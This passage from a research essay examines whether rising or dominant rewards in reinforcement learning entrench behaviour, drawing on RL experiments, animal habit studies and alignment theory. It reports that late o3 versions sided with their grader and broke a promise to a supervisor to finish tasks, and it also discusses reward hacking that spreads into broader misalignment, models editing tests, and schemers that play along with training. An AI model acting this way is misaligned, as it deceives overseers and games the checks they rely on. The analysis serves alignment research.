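| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any weight smaller than the correctness weight is safe, and 0 means that even a weight of 0.001 was too large. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for one problem may be unsafe for another.

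When careful answers succeed half the time, a weight of 0.4 is safe if the program already answers carefully but not if it mostly gives easy answers. This suggests that a gradual increase could do less harm than a large weight from the start, because the program would have time to learn careful answers while the weight was still low. The hypothesis about rising rewards predicts the opposite, though the calculation compares only different starting points at a fixed weight.

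A constant weight can also become more influential as training goes on. *SmartThinker* (2026) derives a limit on the weight of a length penalty, above which training makes some correct answers less likely because they are too long. Suppose one of eight answers is correct but far too long and has a length penalty of 1, while the other seven have none. The limit is 0.57 if four of the eight answers are wrong, but only 0.14 if one is wrong. A weight of 0.3 therefore starts below the limit but exceeds it as the model improves, and training then discourages long correct answers. This happens because correctness varies less between answers, so length accounts for more of the difference in their rewards. An observer could easily mistake this for the effect of a growing reward.

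Liu and colleagues found weights unreliable in a different way. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the length limit. That rate clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

A more dependable remedy is to withhold the easy reward from wrong answers. In the version that Li and colleagues used, with $r_c$ for correctness and $r_b$ for brevity, the total is

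$$R = r_c\,\frac{1+\lambda r_b}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer of any length gets a reward of 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1, so a bare guess is rewarded only when it is right. In the mathematical model, training now moves towards careful answers from any starting point, provided they are sometimes correct. In the experiment, the larger Qwen3 model kept most of its accuracy, with a pass@4 of 0.581 instead of 0.634, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than when it was rewarded for correctness alone. Accuracy changed little when the researchers varied $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 4.

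Long correct answers still need some reward. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers that were both correct and short, and the larger model's score collapsed to 0.219. That rule gave the full reward for a lucky guess but nothing for a correct answer that worked through the problem at length.

Liu and colleagues had similar success with conditional rewards. When they gave a 7-billion-parameter model the length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under GDPO, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Reducing the weight of the length reward also had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditional.

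This remedy requires the developer to know which reward matters most. Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each reward alone and giving priority to the one that changes it least, since tricks such as bare guessing differ greatly from the model's normal answers. This method picked correctness every time. They acknowledge that a reward that changes the model little may not be the right one, and that their method does not handle several equally important goals. Their proofs cover only two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and the easy rewards in the experiments were synthetic. One was for shorter answers, which a developer might well want, and another was for negative numbers, which imitates a faulty checker.

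### Changing the weights during training

Several methods change a reward's weight during training, which is closer to the treatment in the hypothesis. Most reduce the weight of a reward that the model already earns. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) lowers the weight for length as the length reward approaches its maximum, and *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) shifts the emphasis from brevity to correctness as answers become more concise. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests changes to images, and it adjusts two of its five reward weights according to whether the suggestions meet targets for length and diversity.

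Yuan and colleagues also raise weights, but only for rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and they reduce the others. In the mathematics experiment, the weight for correctness rose while accuracy lagged, and the model ended with an average accuracy of 60.7 per cent instead of 37.5. Its format and length scores were about 70, lower than with equal weights but higher than before training. Raising the relative weight of correctness therefore made the result more balanced, because correctness was the reward that was losing.

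Giving correctness a fixed, higher weight helped less. Accuracy was 45.9 per cent when correctness had twice the weight of each other reward throughout training, and 57.4 per cent when training started with those weights and the method then adjusted them. This shows that adjusting the weights in response to the model's progress helps, but none of these comparisons tests whether a gradual change in weight works differently from a sudden change to the same value.

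A reward can affect a model's answers even after the reward is removed. One method that Li and colleagues tested for comparison raised the weight for brevity while fewer than half the answers were short and lowered it once more than half were. As the models switched to bare guesses, the weight fell to zero within about twenty updates, and training continued on correctness alone. Both Qwen3 models still ended with nine-token answers, and the larger one had a pass@4 of 0.222, compared with 0.634 when correctness was the only reward from the start. Two Llama models trained the same way remained more than 60 per cent accurate.

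The Qwen3 models kept guessing after brevity stopped earning any reward, which is strong dominance as measured by persistence. The likely cause is a lack of exploration, which also kept the farm program picking apples. A model that only guesses can still learn which guesses are more often right, but it produces no worked solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce.

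## Whether a dominant behaviour is a dominant goal

The Qwen3 models that kept guessing after brevity had stopped earning reward behaved as though short answers were their goal, but a behaviour can dominate without a goal behind it. In a habit, a familiar situation triggers the behaviour whether or not the agent still values the result. Another agent may do the same thing because it wants something in the world, such as food or working software, or because it wants reward itself. An agent that wants reward itself would drop the behaviour as soon as something else earned more reward.

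As long as training continues unchanged, an observer may be unable to tell an agent with a habit of picking apples from one that pursues reward. They pose different dangers once the situation changes, because the agent that pursues reward might tamper with the reward counter, while the one with the habit leaves it alone.

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists distinguish habits from goals with outcome devaluation, a test that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced in 1981. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever absent, the experimenter gives the rat the same pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. The experimenter continues until the rat eats far fewer pellets. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but no pellets come out.

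The lever delivers no pellets during the test, because otherwise any rat would soon learn that pressing now brings something disgusting. Without pellets, a rat has a reason to press less only if it remembers what the lever used to deliver and no longer wants it. So a rat that presses less than control rats, which had the pellets and the sickness on different days, was working for the food. A rat that presses as much as the controls, even though it would refuse the pellet, is pressing out of habit. In a gentler version, instead of being made sick, the rat eats its fill of pellets just before it gets the lever back.

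Devaluation cannot distinguish a goal about food from a goal of reward itself, because a pellet that makes a rat sick is worse both as food and as reward.

### Practice, surprise and reward size

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that moderately trained rats press a lever less for spoiled food, while extensively trained rats tend to keep pressing. If this were a general rule, a reward that rose over many weeks would often produce a habit.

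Practice alone is not always enough to form a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could form a habit after about 360 rewarded lever presses when the lever worked throughout the session. When the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, their pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. About half of those tones had ended without a food pellet. Rats did form a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but others with the same number of rewarded presses and pellets in only half of the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their behaviour when its result is certain.

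Habits are also easier to undo than people often assume. A single session with a different kind of pellet made rats sensitive to devaluation again. So did an unexpected meal of another food before the test, and so did moving the rats to a different box.

This suggests that noticeable increases in reward could delay the formation of a habit or break an existing one, because each increase is a surprise. A very slow rise might not surprise the animal enough to do either. This is an extrapolation, since the surprises in these experiments were new foods and unexpected meals, not larger portions.

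Other experiments with rats have had conflicting results on whether long practice makes behaviour insensitive to outcome devaluation. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats became insensitive within six sessions when the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, even after at least 100 sessions of training, rats pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk it. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training but not at the end or at the beginning, when long practice could not have caused the insensitivity.

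In people, the effect of practice has been hard to find. A 2009 study reported that participants who had just eaten their fill of a snack kept working for it more after three days of training than after one. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through extra training and failed each time, including twice with the original task. In one of the other experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one side. Students who had practised for 99 trials were no more likely to keep protecting the disconnected wrist than those who had practised for six.

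*The evaluation of devaluation* argues that many apparent habits in the snack task are not habits. Experimenters cannot force people to eat a snack until they are sick of it, so some participants may keep working for it because they still want it. Other researchers think that participants form habits so quickly that extra training has no further effect. Extra training also had no effect in a version of the task that used money instead of food.

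None of these experiments compared small rewards with large ones. Sheehan, Drickamer and colleagues came closer in *Frustration, Overtraining, and Habit Formation*, where they overtrained rats with a lever that paid 12 pellets and then reduced the reward. The rats quickly reversed their preference. The researchers suggest that the rats had formed something like a habit, probably because of the extra sessions with the large reward. But rats that change their choice when the reward shrinks seem to be responding to its value. The extra training also gave the rats more exposure to the large reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward size.

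### Reward as a force that shapes the network

Researchers cannot make a neural network averse to its reward, and they disagree about what kind of goal, if any, training leaves in it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward does not automatically become the agent's goal. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

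Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active in its network at those moments are for recognising and grasping rubbish, so each update strengthens them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but it still has no reason to press the button, because nothing in its training strengthened an interest in it. If the robot has come to care about tidiness, it has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would retrain the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

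Textbook language obscures the difference between an agent's goal and the reward that trains it. Yang and colleagues, for example, follow convention in saying that the agent's ultimate goal is to learn a policy that maximises reward. But in policy-gradient training, the reward only multiplies the update, and the trained network need not receive or predict it. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states an agent pursues from the success metric that shapes the agent. After training stops, the agent still acts on its targets, but the metric no longer changes them.

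On this view, a larger reward at most produces a stronger update to the same computations. A growing reward would entrench the robot's interest in rubbish without turning it into an interest in reward.

One objection is that some learning algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent carries out. A person whose brain met the proofs' conditions would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, however little they had wanted to try it.

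Training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that aim at it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also favours agents that aim at whatever always accompanies it. If the robot earns reward only when rubbish is in the bin, aiming to get rubbish into the bin will earn it as much as aiming at reward.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some programs choose actions by predicting how much reward will follow. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the argument that reward is not the target to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. That still covers most language-model training.

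Language models pose a more serious problem for the argument because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Representations of what a grader rewards can therefore be active when a reward arrives, and by Turner's own reasoning the update would strengthen them. Turner has since accepted this point, but still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce an agent that prioritises the reward signal over its other goals.

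### Several drives in one agent

Shard theory extends this view. According to *Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview, reinforcement builds many separate drives, or "shards", each active in the situations where it used to earn reward. For example, a baby that happens to get a lollipop into its mouth becomes more likely to reach for bright red discs. As these drives grow more sophisticated, they start to plan, compete and bargain with one another.

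According to the theory, most people avoid heroin, despite knowing how rewarding it would be, because they foresee that it would strengthen one drive at the expense of everything else they care about, and their other drives keep them away. An agent with enough foresight might avoid an activity with a fast-growing reward for the same reason. But the agent would need some control over its own experience, and a language model in training usually gets the problems its developer chooses.

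Shard theory does not rule out dominance. *Shard Theory* predicts that drives capable of planning will work around simpler ones, so a reward that kept strengthening one drive might let it overrule the rest. The overview also states that the theory has no good account of how people become better at learning from their mistakes and will probably turn out to be wrong.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

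Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from a similar mechanism and reach a less reassuring conclusion. In their model, a motive gains influence over an agent to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. An agent that pursues reward does well because it does whatever scores highest. What they call a schemer, an agent that plays along with training to gain power for some other purpose, also does well. A patchwork of narrow drives can do equally well if it covers every situation in training.

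They argue that varied tasks favour a general motive over a patchwork of narrow drives. When an agent meets a new kind of task, it may have no suitable narrow drive yet, but it may be able to work out what would score well. A general motive such as pursuing reward then produces the right behaviour, and the training update strengthens that motive. Language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising every sentence for much the same reason.

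An obvious reply is that training may not be varied enough. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one drive for each kind would be enough. They also expect real models to fall short of the best possible behaviour and to keep much of what they learned from text, partly because the models never try some tricks that would earn more reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an agent's own reflection might change its motives.

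Both sides accept that training strengthens whatever produces rewarded behaviour, and that several motives can fit the same training. They disagree mainly about how varied the training is and whether the agent already thinks about its grader.

Neither account gives a growing reward a special role, and the argument from variety may even count against such a role. Suppose a coding agent earns one reward for passing tests and another for good style, and the two vary equally and independently. Test results then correlate at 0.71 with the total reward. Multiplying the test reward by 10 raises the correlation to 0.995. An agent that cares only about tests now earns almost as much as one that pursues the total, so training does little to favour the more general motive.

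### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right, where the coin had been during training, rather than to go for the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The experiment varied the coin's position, not the size of the reward.

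Testing whether a language model pursues reward requires something like devaluation. The researcher has to change what the model believes about the outcome without giving it new practice in the behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with invented documents. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

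They write thousands of articles, memos and other texts in which the grader rewards one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these texts and a second copy on texts with the preferences swapped. Both copies then write ordinary programs. If $R_1$ is the share of programs with double quotation marks in the first copy and $R_2$ the share in the second, the effect of the grader is

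$$R_1 - R_2$$

A positive value means that the model followed the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The opposing party is necessary because a helpful model given information only about the grader might infer that users like double quotation marks too. The documents never show an AI acting on the grader's preferences, so the model cannot copy that behaviour from them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less across versions.

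In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents stated that the grader rewarded either finished tasks or honesty, and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the other:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
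| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed honesty was rewarded.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain. The versions differed in how much training they had received but not in the size of their rewards, so the experiment supports an effect of continued training and doesn't test the effect of growing reward magnitude.

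It also does not show that o3 had become a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise both finishes the task and earns the reward. One transcript comes closer, in which a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even ones and chose to satisfy the grader. However, the researchers picked that example by hand, and their method cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose.

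Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to find out whether a dominant behaviour reflects a dominant goal. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 both reasoned about the grader in about 30 per cent of transcripts. Some models recognise such a test and side with the user because they expect the test to reward that. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even when the model did not mention grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that it earned some of that reward by tracking the grader. None of these results comes from comparing different reward sizes.

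### When reward hacking spreads

Højmark and colleagues describe a November 2025 result from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training a model on overt reward hacking also made it misbehave in response to unrelated prompts. If the model had learned only a narrow trick, the misbehaviour should have stayed where the trick worked. The effect depended on which behaviour earned the reward rather than on the reward's size.

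Results from inoculation prompting point the same way. In this technique, developers change the training instructions to permit the behaviour that earns reward. The model can still earn reward by cheating, but cheating no longer violates its instructions, and less misconduct spreads to other situations. If the spread depended only on how strongly the reward reinforced cheating, changing the instructions should make little difference. However, models trained this way can still misbehave in some situations.

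*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It proposes that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, rewarding the assistant for forbidden cheating may favour a character who cheats in general, whereas cheating with permission reveals little about character.

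Reward hacking does not always spread into broader misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, and it scored zero on their main test for misalignment. They found some subtler misbehaviour, and an internal feature they associate with a toxic character became more active. The model learned from recorded examples, so the experiment did not vary reward magnitude.

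Reward hacking also seems to make models more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models that learned to edit the tests meant to check their code. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model followed the grader's preference for one style of code. The average effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the increase. This study also compared models with and without the training, rather than small and large rewards.

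### An agent paid ever more for passing tests

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively whether an agent has goals. But different assumptions about an agent's goal lead to different predictions, which experimenters can check.

Take a coding agent whose reward for passing a set of tests rises from 1 point to 10 over several months. By the end, it passes nearly every test. It might have learned to aim for working software, for passing tests or for a high score from the grader. It might also have a habit, a routine of edits that usually makes the tests pass. The following situations would tell these apart:

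| What the agent learned | A test demands a wrong result | The agent believes the grader now scores only short reports | The usual edits stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Makes the usual edits | Makes the usual edits | Repeats them anyway |
| Goal of working software | Writes correct code and fails the test | Still writes working code | Looks for another way to fix the code |
| Goal of passing tests | Satisfies the wrong test | Still makes the tests pass | Looks for another way to pass |
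| Goal of a high score | Satisfies the wrong test | Writes a short report and neglects the tests | Looks for another way to score |

The incorrect test identifies an agent that cares about working software. The change in grading shows whether an agent cares about passing tests or about its score, provided the agent learns of the change without being retrained on it.

If all the tests are correct during training, the three goals earn the same reward as each other at 1 point and at 10, so the increase does not favour any of them. If some tests are wrong, the increase can favour satisfying the tests over writing correct code. Suppose that, on tasks with a wrong test, the reference policy is equally likely to write correct code, which earns nothing, and code that satisfies the test. With a fixed KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy satisfies the wrong test 73 per cent of the time when this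 earns 1 point and 99.995 per cent when it earns 10. Under GRPO, normalisation would remove this effect if no other reward were involved.

A larger reward can therefore push an agent away from working software and towards passing tests. It does not push the agent any further towards pursuing the score, since passing the tests already earns the full reward. A researcher could test whether a gradual rise has an effect of its own by giving the same three situations to this agent and to one that received 10 points from the start.

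## Should training avoid rising rewards? The argument premise by premise

If a larger reward can push a coding agent away from working software and towards merely passing tests, developers might prefer training schedules in which rewards never rise. The argument for such schedules has four premises:

1. Training raises the effective reward for some objectives over time.
2. Such a rise concentrates behaviour on those objectives.
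3. The concentration harms other objectives, including safety.
4. Lowering the reward later does not undo the harm.

If all four premises are true, reward schedules should avoid steep or unbounded rises. Each premise holds for some kinds of training and fails for others, and no published experiment appears to have shown all four at once. The premises support limiting how far one reward may outgrow other rewards and the penalties that restrain it, but they don't support banning every rise. None of them depends on the rise being gradual.

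### Does training raise the effective reward?

The effective reward is the strength of a reward relative to whatever competes with it or holds it back, such as other rewards or a KL penalty. It can rise while the reward's magnitude stays the same.

Larger rewards for the same success are rare, and GRPO would cancel them out anyway.

More training is not the same as a larger reward either. Under GRPO, a constant reward reinforces right answers less as the model improves. When two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73. When seven are right, the advantage is 0.38, and when all eight are right, it is zero. This is a serious objection to the first premise.

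Developers can keep the advantage from shrinking by moving to harder tasks. *expo* (2026) concentrates training on questions that the model gets right about half the time. *SWEAR* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about audio, introduces harder samples as the model's rewards improve. However, harder tasks don't make a success worth more than it was at the start.

A weaker KL penalty does raise the effective reward. The best policy depends on the reward divided by the penalty's weight $\beta$, and normalisation doesn't cancel a change in $\beta$. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write database queries and lowered $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero. The first cut has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the normalised reward by five. After the second, nothing in the objective keeps the model close to its starting point.

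Resetting the reference policy is a less obvious way to weaken the penalty. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty can come to dominate a long training run and shrink the updates, so its recipe periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its reference during training. If the model reached the best policy before every reset, its policy after $n$ rounds would be

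$$\pi_n(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(n\,r(a)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. Ten rounds with a constant reward would then have the same result as one round with a reward ten times as large. In the earlier example with actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, the better action's share would rise from 55 per cent after the first round to 88 per cent after the tenth. Real models probably stop well short of the best policy between resets, so the effect should be smaller, but it has no built-in ceiling.

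Other published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how they treat the penalty:

- *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends removing it when an automatic checker gives the reward. A learned reward model is reliable only near the text it was trained on, so the penalty keeps the model there, but a checker has no such limit. *ToolRL* (2025), which taught models to call software tools, also left the penalty out.
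- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a weight of just 0.0001 prevented this.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) raised the weight tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, for a second stage on challenging problems, to stop a well-trained model from drifting.
- *SWEAR* reduces the weight by up to half on problems that the model rates as difficult.

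If the penalty is left out from the start, the effective reward is high but doesn't rise. According to *expo*, most methods that build on GRPO keep a fixed weight. The first premise therefore holds for some recipes, mainly those that loosen the penalty or shift weight between rewards, but not for language-model training in general.

### Does a rise concentrate behaviour?

When one reward grows faster than another, behaviour clearly shifts towards it. In the earlier example with a fixed KL penalty, raising one action's reward from 0.5 to 1.5 increased its share of choices from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. But entropy collapse also occurs with a constant reward, so behaviour can narrow without any rise. If all rewards rise in proportion, it is less obvious why behaviour should narrow at all.

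Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, tested such a shared rise. They multiplied all rewards by a factor that grew at a steady rate throughout training. In one experiment, a program crossed a slippery grid towards either a nearby goal worth 0.25 or a distant goal worth 1. Lee and colleagues counted a run as trapped if the final policy reached the nearby goal more often than the distant one. They trained 32 programs at each rate of growth, under two exploration schedules:

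| Growth per 100,000 steps | Total growth over the run | Trapped, less exploration | Trapped, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 19% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.7-fold | 28% | 0% |
| 50% | 3,300-fold | 94% | 59% |
| 100% | about a million-fold | 100% | 97% |

At 10 per cent growth, the nearby goal trapped nine programs instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance. It trapped most of them at steeper growth rates, but only when those rates made rewards thousands of times as large.

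Lee and colleagues blame the extra weight that rising rewards give to recent experience. A program that has stopped visiting the distant goal still values it on the old scale, while its estimate for the nearby goal keeps growing. If rewards double every 100,000 steps, the nearby goal's 0.25 becomes 1 after 200,000 steps, and it looks as good as the distant goal used to. If rewards grow by 10 per cent every 100,000 steps, this takes about 1.45 million of the 2 million steps. More exploration helps because the program keeps updating its estimate for the distant goal.

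This experiment varied how steeply rewards rose. No group received the final reward from the start or in one jump, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of raising rewards gradually.

How much a given increase in reward concentrates behaviour also depends on the model. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool for zooming into images. The bonus made one model call the tool far more often, but it had much less effect on a newer model that was already more familiar with zooming.

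### Does concentration harm other objectives?

One objective harms another when they compete for the same output. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes image generators rewarded for legible text. When the older model that anchored training changed quickly, the generators learned faster, but their images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found similar damage from a text reward. In a simulated example, a weak KL penalty severely reduced variety, while a strong one prevented the model from increasing its reward. The paper's remedy is to apply the penalty only to images with suspiciously high scores, which are those that other reward models rank much lower. Penalising about 10 per cent of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

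Separate tasks compete less directly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) notes that training DeepMind's agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning gives language models more depth in the trained areas but less breadth, because a long task that ends in success or failure provides at most one bit of information. This is a reason to expect untrained abilities to improve less, but not to expect them to get worse.

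The same training can harm a related skill in one model and improve it in another. *ToolRL* measured how often models recognised that none of the available tools suited a request. After training on tool use, this rate fell from 82 to 56 per cent in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but rose from 56 to 85 per cent in one with 3 billion.

Training for safety need not damage reasoning. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trained models to resist attempts to elicit harmful answers, without any reasoning problems in the training data. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of attacks on one test fell from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent, while its score on competition mathematics stayed at about 71.6. This is evidence against the idea that a narrow reward always erodes everything else. It does not show whether a growing reward for reasoning would weaken safety, which is the more worrying possibility.

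There is a theoretical reason to worry about that direction. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a KL penalty, the objective does not depend on the original model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. Such an objective does nothing to preserve safe behaviour that a model learned before reinforcement learning.

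The risk is greatest where behaving safely reduces the agent's reward. If an agent gets more and more reward for finishing tasks, its incentive to skip asking for permission grows. Getting better at algebra, by contrast, gives it no reason to help with a crime.

### Does lowering the reward undo the harm?

The best evidence that it may not comes from the Qwen3 models that kept guessing after brevity had stopped earning reward. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a model was rewarded first for using image tools and then only for correct answers. It went on making three to five tool calls per problem, while a model rewarded only for correct answers from the start made about one. The continued tool use may have been useful, since the accuracy reward would keep reinforcing calls that helped the model find the answer.

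In both cases, the persistence followed a temporary reward, not a slow rise to a high one. Besides lowering the reward, developers can use demonstrations to bring back behaviour that the model no longer tries by itself. They can also return to a copy of the model saved before the problem began, which is impossible with an animal. The harm to a model therefore lasts only if its developers miss the problem or decide that the lost training is too expensive to repeat.

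A mild rise may even make a program more adaptable. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run forwards for a million steps, then rewarded it for running backwards. The robot recovered faster after the switch when rewards grew by 2 per cent every 100,000 steps than when they stayed constant, though it later performed similarly under both schemes. Rewards had grown by only 22 per cent by the switch, so the result is little evidence about steep rises.

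### Where the comparison with addiction breaks down

Addiction makes the danger of rising rewards easy to imagine. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) adapted a model of natural addiction to a program that plays the video game Snake. They added a "drug" seed alongside the usual healthy one and worked out when the program would develop an addictive policy. Their simulations showed that this can happen, at least when the designer adds the drug to the game.

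Two parts of the comparison hold up well. Animals and programs both have a limited amount of behaviour to divide, whether that is an afternoon or a single answer. Both also learn from prediction errors, so an unexpectedly large reward can change either of them. Other parts do not carry over to ordinary training:

- Hunger and withdrawal change what a reward is worth to an animal. A program has no such needs unless its designer builds them in.
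- An animal can develop tolerance, so that the same dose has less effect. A program's baseline may rise as it succeeds more often, but this does not make it seek a larger reward to feel normal.
- A rat decides when to take another infusion, which allows its intake to escalate. A language model in training gets the problems and rewards that its developers choose, unless it finds a way to tamper with the grader.
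- The value of brain stimulation levels off as the current becomes stronger. A number can go on growing.

A program has no bodily needs and doesn't build tolerance, so it lacks much of what drives escalation in animals. But a reward that never levels off can outgrow competing rewards without limit, so the comparison with addiction can also understate the danger.

### Keeping rewards constant and on a common scale

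The simplest alternative to a rising reward is to keep every reward within a small, fixed range. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026) describes an earlier reward function that gave around 100 points per step. Its large rewards caused the part of the program that estimated value to produce such large gradients that it dominated the part that chose actions. The new function gave around 1 point per step, which kept the two parts in balance, and the policy began to improve as soon as the value estimates had warmed up. The new function also rewarded different things, so the smaller scale may not be the only reason for the improvement.

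Automatic normalisation removes most of the effect of rising rewards, but it does not reliably improve learning. Lee and colleagues tested two methods, dividing rewards by the running standard deviation of either the rewards or the returns. Neither method beat unnormalised rewards on average across eight robot tasks.

Normalisation can also erase differences that the developer intended. If a serious failure should count a hundred times as much as a minor one, a system that rescales each kind of reward separately will lose that difference unless the developer restores it with weights.

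### Rewards with diminishing returns

A reward can also limit its own influence. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two objectives, A and B. If every unit earns a fixed reward, the best plan puts all 10 units into whichever objective pays more, even if the difference is tiny. If the reward for each objective grows with the logarithm of the effort $x$ spent on it, the agent maximises

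$$w_A\log x_A + w_B\log x_B$$

and the best share for A is $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$. Raising A's weight from 1 to 10 then increases its share from 50 to 91 per cent. A dominates by share of effort, but B never disappears.

Suppose an agent loses $w(h-h^*)^2$ points when a level $h$ differs from its target $h^*$. Raising $w$ does not move the target, so the agent has more reason to hit it precisely but no reason to overshoot.

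According to *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2022 that agents need several objectives, including safety, and Smith and colleagues (2023) proposed combining rewards through functions with diminishing returns. One aim is to limit Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would act in line with such rewards over 100 steps. Each model received the rules, its past actions and a separate score for each objective. Both kept a single level near its target. With two objectives, they often behaved sensibly at first and then pursued only one.

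In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku could divide up to 10 units per step between two goals with logarithmic rewards. It split them fairly evenly at first, but gave everything to the first goal from step 11 until the end. At that point, 10 units earned about 0.9 points on the favoured goal and would have earned 6.3 on the neglected one. The model also lost 460 points per step because of the imbalance.

In another run, GPT-4o mini was supposed to keep two levels near 100. It added ever larger amounts to one of them, eventually more than 300 units at a time, and overshot the target by nearly 11,000. Each unit it added earned 1 point, but by then every unit above the target subtracted 10 points per step.

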